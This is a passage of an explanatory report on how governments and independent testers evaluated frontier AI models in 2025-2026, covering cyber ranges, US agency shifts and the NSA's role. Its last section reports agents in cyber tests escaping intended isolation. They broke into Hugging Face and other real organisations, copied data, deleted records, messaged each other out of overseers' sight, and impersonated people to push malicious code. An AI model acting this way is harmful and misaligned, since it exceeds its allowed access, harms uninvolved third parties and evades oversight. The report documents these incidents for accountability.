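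Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes how different versions of Mythos Preview confused the debate. Some people had tested an earlier version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while others tested a later, stronger one. Several benchmarks were also too easy to show the difference. An outside tester therefore needs to know which version it has, and has to rely on the developer for that information.

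In July the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judged it well below the leading models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its single complete attack still mattered because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, after which anyone with enough computing power could run it without a company monitoring its use.

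Running the test costs far less than building it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one attempt with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole attack on average, so The Last Ones was no longer hard enough to show the limits of what the best models could do.

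UK AISI had already started on harder ranges. It worked with SpecterOps again on one of them, Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network of an invented research company, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators. The builders planted no route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route.

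Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. Work on the range took five months, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Both successful models devised and tested ways to break in, and built or repaired the tools they needed.

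Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger evidence than three in ten. Even on a cautious calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions was probably above 74%. But a mistake in the network's setup made the conditions easier than UK AISI had intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models could reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The institute plans to fix this and to test models from outside and inside the network.

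Other conditions also helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, one important Windows protection was disabled, the software lacked recent security updates and no human team was defending the network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But UK AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

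In the laboratory forecasts, specialists overestimated what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but in the Zero Energy forecasts they underestimated what late-2026 models could do to a network. Specialists are needed to build a test and interpret its results, but their predictions can't replace running it.

### What only a state can supply

Intelligence about adversaries is the hardest expertise to find outside government. Security firms see many attacks on their clients, but they can't lawfully intercept a hostile group's messages or read an intelligence service's files on it. Secrecy law also keeps most nuclear-weapon knowledge inside government. In Zero Energy, the state's most distinctive contribution came after the scoring, which showed a success rate of 12 out of 12 but not how secure the simulated network was compared with real ones. Haigh could compare it with the organisations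 his agency advises, and noted that it might be more secure than many of them.

Governments and developers can hire most of the scientific and engineering knowledge. Virologists outside government wrote questions that stumped other virologists, a private company ran DualChem, and even a state institute that could consult intelligence colleagues asked a private firm to help build its ranges. They can also hire experts in experimental design, and testers could probably make better use of that expertise. Statisticians are much easier to find than weapons experts, yet trials large enough to detect a moderate effect remain rare, mainly because they are expensive to run.

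Developers probably have the most expertise in elicitation, since they know their own models best and can test them every day. UK AISI and private firms have also become quite skilled at it, as their results on the Astra models show, but they still depend on the developer to give them the right version of a model and enough time to test it. If developers help with elicitation and leave others to assess the results, testers can use the developers' knowledge without letting a company judge its own product.

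## June 2025 to December 2026: US testing shifts from a civilian centre to the NSA

Until mid-2026 the US government relied mainly on a civilian centre inside NIST to assess developers' models. In June 2026 President Trump made the director of the NSA responsible for the key judgement about cyber dangers, and the civilian centre lost much of its public role.

### A new name and a mandate to study Chinese models

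In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), the centre would stay within NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Biden had already made the institute the companies' main contact, so the bigger change was in what the government wanted it to test.

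Under Trump's AI Action Plan, released that July, CAISI was to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. In the first of these evaluations, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than the best American ones. When NIST released the results, it listed other new tasks for CAISI: tracking how widely people were adopting foreign systems, comparing countries' progress, and looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models.

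CAISI tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it roughly as capable as the best models of about eight months earlier. CAISI compares models on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

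General rankings of this kind do not measure uplift, but CAISI also tested safeguards. In July 2026 it examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 was possibly harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models with public weights, but NIST (2026) noted that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

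CAISI did not need the Chinese companies' permission to run these tests, because the weights were public. The results suited an administration that wanted American companies to stay ahead, so their publication does little to show whether the centre could have published findings its superiors disliked.

### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and specialists from other agencies could take part in the testing, including in classified settings.

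Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft, besides handing over models, plans to work with government scientists to find ways of provoking unexpected behaviour and to build datasets and testing procedures. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

Forty evaluations is far more than the institutes had published in 2024, but NIST did not say how many took place before release, which dangers they covered or whether any led a company to change a model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that CAISI had far fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought the partnerships might provide more of both. If the developers supply those resources, however, CAISI will depend more heavily on the companies it tests.

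### How Claude Mythos Preview changed minds

The administration had favoured light regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic called it "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity, gave access only to selected organisations and briefed senior US officials. Gold reported that the model alarmed governments, banks and utility companies, and that by early May the White House was considering a formal review process for new models.

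Mythos Preview changed the argument partly because its ability to find software flaws is useful for both attack and defence. A bank that gets such a model first can repair flaws in its software before criminals find them. Anthropic, a private company, had decided who would get that head start. It estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

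Trump planned to sign an order on the review process on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the two texts. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

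Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the delay but lost the larger fight, since "practically the same document was signed anyway". Some people who wanted stronger rules also criticised the plan. The blogger thezvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, two prominent commentators on AI policy, thought the proposed regime was probably worse than nothing.

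### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for developers, which has three parts:

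1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get early use of the model.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners, although several news reports described them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to release a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public's. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a single day would still meet the terms.

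The order gives the NSA director the central judgement, but its wording leaves some doubt about what that judgement is. The sentence about the director follows one about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director decides where to set it. BGR and the law firm Wilson Sonsini take it to mean that the director decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. On either reading, the director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department where appropriate. NIST is not on that list and has only a consulting role in designing the process. The order does not mention CAISI.

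| | CAISI's agreements, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | National security and public safety | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Main judge | Civilian centre, with help from other agencies | NSA director |
| Early access | Before public release, for a period NIST did not announce | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Tests | Some public, some classified | Classified |
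| Power to block a release | None | None |

In a memorandum of October 2024, Biden had already told the NSA to develop classified cyber tests, but these supplemented voluntary testing led by the civilian institute. Under Trump's order, the NSA decides whether the rest of the process applies.

The order also bars the use of its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer can refuse to take part, or release a model despite a bad result. Designation as a covered frontier model imposes no duties. But Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the bar on licensing does not cover export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. The president can still demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did.

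Developers cannot easily predict the result. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", but a company without cleared staff and computers could hardly do that with a classified test. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for a reply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that a developer would have little opportunity to dispute a designation because it could not see the standard or much of the evidence.

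### Who leads on biology and chemistry

A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Its developer could still take it to CAISI under the voluntary agreements. However, while Trump named a lead agency for cyber testing, he has not publicly named one for biological and chemical testing.

In practice, CAISI seems to have kept much of this work. In July, Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still listed limiting adversaries' chances of using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons among the centre's aims. CAISI had just tested GLM-5.2's biological safeguards, and in October Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre. The TRAINS Taskforce also gives CAISI access to specialists in other departments. For nuclear weapons, secrecy law still favours testing by NNSA.

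CAISI's formal position is weaker because its lead role came from Biden's 2024 memorandum, whose status is unclear. In June 2026 Trump issued a new national security memorandum on AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it called for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models from foreign adversaries. The memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

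CAISI is left to do the biological and chemical testing without a clear mandate, and the NSA could not easily take over. The NSA employs experts in codes and computer networks, and nothing in the order suggests that it could judge a laboratory protocol. If CAISI lost staff or money, the government would have to rebuild this testing elsewhere, probably around the Energy Department's laboratories. It would be unwise to rely on the cyber process to fill the gap, because a model's hacking score is weak evidence of how much it could help someone with laboratory work.

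### Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources told the Journal that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally.

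The sources described a struggle inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in judging models. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Sacks had warned that over-eager testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. A White House spokeswoman denied any division and praised Cairncross's work.

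OpenAI sided with CAISI. It discussed the centre's importance with officials, and a policy paper it published around the same time called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the centre could do sophisticated testing. OpenAI had worked with the centre's testers since 2024 and knew how good they were. It also had a reason to prefer CAISI, a civilian tester that could not delay a release, to an intelligence agency whose standards it could not see.

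The halt was partial. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, the same month, a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Both reports fit the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models. The loss of information about American models is more serious, because the centre can test them before release and most Americans are more likely to use them. UK AISI continued to publish results for OpenAI's models, so in December Americans had to rely on a British report for a government assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra.

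That comparison also weakens the argument that security work rules out publishing results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network that UK AISI used to test the Astra models, and the institute still published detailed results.

### An unclassified framework that the public cannot read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time but would not release it. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. A White House official said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

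OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House agreed to let the companies keep running A/B tests without government interference while they developed a product. In these tests, different users get different versions of a model. This may be a reasonable limit on government oversight, since developers run such tests constantly, but it could also let users try a version before the government has assessed it. Outsiders cannot tell, because they do not know how the framework defines a test or how many users it may involve.

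On 4 August, officials met the three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the text "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Forlini could not establish whether the government was protecting national security, avoiding outside comment or acting for some other reason.

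The government has good reason to hide the benchmark, since a public list of test attacks would show adversaries which methods it knows about. But without revealing the tests, it could still publish the procedure, including who receives a model, how long an assessment takes, what protects the developer's secrets and how a company can object. Campus Technology noted that if the procedure stayed secret, customers would be unable to interpret a claim that a model had passed, and small developers would know less about the rules than the large companies that had commented on them.

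Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to senior officials about these problems on 3 August and asked for a public framework with a sound technical basis. They wanted to know how the government would decide that a model was a national-security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

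The senators also argued that businesses and foreign governments might choose Chinese models if American ones faced unpredictable restrictions. The framework may already favour that choice in one respect. In August the White House told developers that the framework would not cover models with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

Officials can test an open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But early access helps defenders most with these models, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. An American company planning to publish a powerful model's weights would apparently have no way to enter the new programme, although it could still approach CAISI.

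### The NSA wants "all the models"

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland that the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models". DiMolfetta reported that Kosiba did not name the companies taking part. ExecutiveGov adds that he did not confirm whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether the voluntary arrangement was fully working.

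Kosiba also discussed buying and using AI. He said rapid improvements were pushing the NSA to adopt newer systems faster, with people checking that their use complied with the law. Access could mean using a company's online service, running a model on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Only some of these uses would help the NSA judge how dangerous a model was for others.

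The NSA has a strong claim to expertise. Its staff study foreign hackers, know about unpublished software flaws and carry out difficult intrusions themselves. They can compare a model's attack with the methods of real intelligence services. They can also test whether a model finds a flaw that the government has kept secret, whereas a civilian tester would probably never learn that such a find mattered.

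The official who decides whether a model is dangerous, however, also commands people who want to use its dangerous abilities. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he set up a joint task force to put commercial models on highly classified networks, with the NSA's AI Security Center supplying most of the technical expertise. A former deputy commander of Cyber Command told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential for offensive and defensive operations, The Decoder reported.

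Such a conflict of interest could make a tester too lenient or too keen to delay a release, but nobody has shown that Rudd has been either. The order reduces the risk slightly by requiring the director to consult CISA, whose job is to defend civilian networks, but the director does not have to follow its advice.

Supporters of the order argue that someone had to organise early access. Tess deBlanc-Knowles identifies two benefits in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of reactions from the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. Developers get clearer expectations, so they do not each have to invent a process as Anthropic did for Mythos. The government gets time to strengthen its own systems and critical infrastructure before a release. Neither benefit depends on publishing what the tests find, and a security agency can use the findings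 immediately.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) objects that the same agency both assesses the models and helps decide which outside organisations get them first. Hickok also points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. The public cannot get the criteria or the results through freedom-of-information requests, and even many security professionals who protect essential services will not learn what the tests found.

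The congressional intelligence committees can examine the NSA's classified programmes, but their members have to know what to ask and cannot tell the public much. Auditors with security clearances could check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to each developer and publish a yes or no, which would reveal almost nothing about the benchmark. The government has not offered such a check, so although the NSA's knowledge is useful, using it brings more secrecy than the tests require.

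### The dispute with Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic shows why consistency matters. In February 2026, the administration banned the company's products from federal agencies during a dispute over limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon later announced agreements to use models from seven AI companies on classified networks, but Anthropic was not one of them, according to Reuters.

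The quarrel soon affected CAISI. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head and lost the job within days. According to a *Washington Post* report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The government could instead have barred Burns only from work on Anthropic's models, since there is a sensible argument for keeping a developer's recent employees away from decisions about that developer. It could also have announced a rule for former staff of any AI company, though a complete ban would leave CAISI with few candidates.

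In June, the same month that Trump ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw both for all customers. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned, Forlini reports. Financial Express, citing Politico, adds that Burns's successor as head of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, held talks with Anthropic executives about restoring access.

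By contrast, officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and the company did not have to withdraw the model. This looks like unequal treatment, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 performed similarly in UK AISI's older network test.

This evidence is far from proof. That test had become too easy to separate the best models, so the NSA could have found a difference that the British result did not show. OpenAI may also have had better safeguards, or may have fixed a similar weakness before release, while Anthropic fixed its own afterwards. The government also still included Anthropic in some work, as the company commented on the draft framework, took part in the August meeting and worked with intelligence agencies on testing classified systems.

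If the government tested both companies' models fairly, it could have dispelled much of the suspicion by saying that it had applied the same threshold to both, whether each model passed, and in general terms what Anthropic had to change. Officials published no such account, so outsiders cannot tell a justified restriction from punishment. This also harms the government, because people could mistake a real warning about an Anthropic model for part of the quarrel.

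### A small centre with no permanent head

Burns's successor was Chris Fall, a neuroscientist by training who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that he was resigning after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. According to MeriTalk, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in addition to his main job.

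The centre changed its name again that autumn, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* explains that Trump had begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September. The renamed centre had no permanent director.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Stein and colleagues collected estimates that CBRN red-teaming of one model could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Brookie and colleagues counted 18 leading models released in eight months, a rate of 27 a year. On these rough figures, testing every model would take between 270 and 2,700 person-months a year. If each member of staff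 cost $250,000 a year, an invented figure, the centre's whole budget would pay for 40 people, or 480 person-months, which is enough for the lowest estimate but less than a fifth of the highest.

At the lowest estimate, CAISI could therefore test every model and have some time left for testing for cyberattacks and everything else. At the highest, testing every model would take more than five times its whole budget. Most models would need less than that, because the highest estimate applied only where the dangers proved serious, but the calculation also leaves out computing power, specialist contractors and laboratory trials. In practice the centre has to choose a few models and rely on other agencies and developers for much of the work.

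AP also reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked to remain anonymous. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. This is plausible, because the centre had no permanent leader and little influence over the June order, and a White House office could persuade other agencies to lend it specialists. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that the emphasis on national security favours secret decisions and diverts attention from consumers, privacy and civil rights.

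An informal reporting line is a particularly poor arrangement for a tester. If the line were formal, Congress and the public would know who had authority over the centre and could hold that person responsible if a report was withheld. The June publication halt had already shown that officials outside NIST could control what the centre released. Staff now report to the White House without any announced rules, which gives them even less protection if they find something embarrassing about a favoured company's model.

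### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The announcement came a few days after the voluntary accord and executive order that Robles (2026) describes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

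The group adopted its charter on 15 October. It must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of that date, and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing it, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That makes the deadline 12 February 2027.

The Force has also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". Because the study covers biosecurity, the government could use it to name a lead agency for the dangers that the June order left out. Trump's technology advisory council will apparently write the study. AP reported that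 Sacks, who had warned against over-eager testing, now sits on that council.

Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Stan reports that their first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The incident reports could show testers how models fail in real use, but they will come only after something has gone wrong and will miss dangers that the developer has not noticed.

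None of the four named leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISSI's testers work. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Michael helps to run the department the NSA belongs to. If the Force recommends a larger role for the NSA, its report will need to explain who would check the agency's judgements and who would test for biological and chemical dangers, which the NSA has no special knowledge of.

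## July to December 2026: independent evaluators gain a larger role, and some tests cause harm

Some tests caused harm while officials in Washington argued over which agency should judge AI models. From July 2026, developers and a government institute disclosed that models taking cyber tests had attacked real organisations unconnected to the tests.

Cyber tests carry this risk because testers remove a model's safeguards and let it work for hours or days as an agent, planning and taking many steps without a person directing each one. Many of these tests rely on a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, to keep the attacks away from real targets.

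### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The company did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

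According to OpenAI, AI agents in a test of its models' hacking skills found a way onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had been running the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, in a sandbox on its own research computers. The agents obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also attacked another outside service and OpenAI's own research network. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

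Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings. In May, agents in training had left messages for one another on an internal system and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later, and agents reached the internet the following day.

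OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders handling incidents had not realised how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious breach, even though speed is one of the best arguments for letting developers run their own tests. Its staff had most of the evidence they needed, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put it together.

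### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Irregular, the security firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, had provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

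In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded the target was real. None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it could reach had not noticed the attacks.

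Anthropic then agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In August, while gathering records for METR before the investigation began, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in another test built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

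Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real internet was part of a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still took harmful actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company deserves credit for correcting its first account, which was too lenient on its models.

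Meta reported a similar problem in early August. It said that a mistake in Irregular's set-up had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to CTV News. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed an unnamed company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery, a news site on cybersecurity and legal technology, reported that Irregular's test environments were also involved in an OpenAI incident separate from the Hugging Face attack.

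According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular emphasised that none of this was a "sandbox escape" and that no problems remained unresolved. The distinction is fair, since Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, but it is a weak defence because an open connection is easier to check for than an unknown flaw in a barrier. Several developers depended on the same small firm, so its mistakes affected tests for all of them. In 2024, OpenAI and RAND had both depended on Gryphon Scientific in a similar way.

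### UK AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two cyber ranges. The government institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

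In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

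Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left, and most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single agent. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI admitted that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction.

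### Poor isolation, unclear responsibility and a bad judgement

| Incident | Who provided the test environment | Main error | Time before the tester noticed | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Isolation failed after staff had missed warnings | Eight days from the start of the break-in | Credentials and internal data exposed, private code copied |
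| Anthropic's four incidents | Irregular | Neither company checked whether the internet was reachable | Up to about seven months | Break-ins at several organisations, data copied and records deleted |
| Meta's incident | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake | Not disclosed | Break-in at one company |
| UK AISI's 19 actions | UK AISI | Internet access allowed without live monitoring | About three days | No harm found |

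OpenAI's main problem was poor isolation, made worse by a slow response. It controlled the models, the sandbox and the alerts, so it could not blame a misunderstanding with a partner. Responsibility was much less clear in Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic wrote prompts that assumed a sealed environment, Irregular provided one that was not sealed, and neither tested the connection or read the logs closely enough to notice. UK AISI was solely responsible for its tests and knew the connection was open, but misjudged what its agents would do with it.

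The government tester did better at noticing and stopping the problem, and it published an account within a week despite the embarrassment. It did no better at prevention, since it had deliberately accepted a risk that OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to avoid. Its alert depended on one agent's conspicuous traffic, and a quieter agent might have continued for longer. A single incident at one institute is too little evidence to conclude that governments are safer testers.

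Badly built tasks contributed to the problems in all three organisations' tests. Many of OpenAI's agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to think that the only solution lay outside the exercise, and Claude looked for targets online after failing to reach the intended ones. Faulty tasks do not account for all the misbehaviour, since some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The specialists who write and check tasks now matter more, because a faulty task can cause damage as well as a misleading score.

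The incidents also reveal a problem with dividing a test between organisations. If one organisation sets the test, another runs it and a third judges it, each can assume that another has checked that the test is isolated. A workable division would make one party responsible for confirming the isolation before the test starts and watching the test, with the power to stop it without asking the others.

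Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, a policy it first set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These conditions are sensible after what happened, but they also give developers another way to decide who may test their models, and a small university group may struggle to meet them.

### METR investigates OpenAI

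On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

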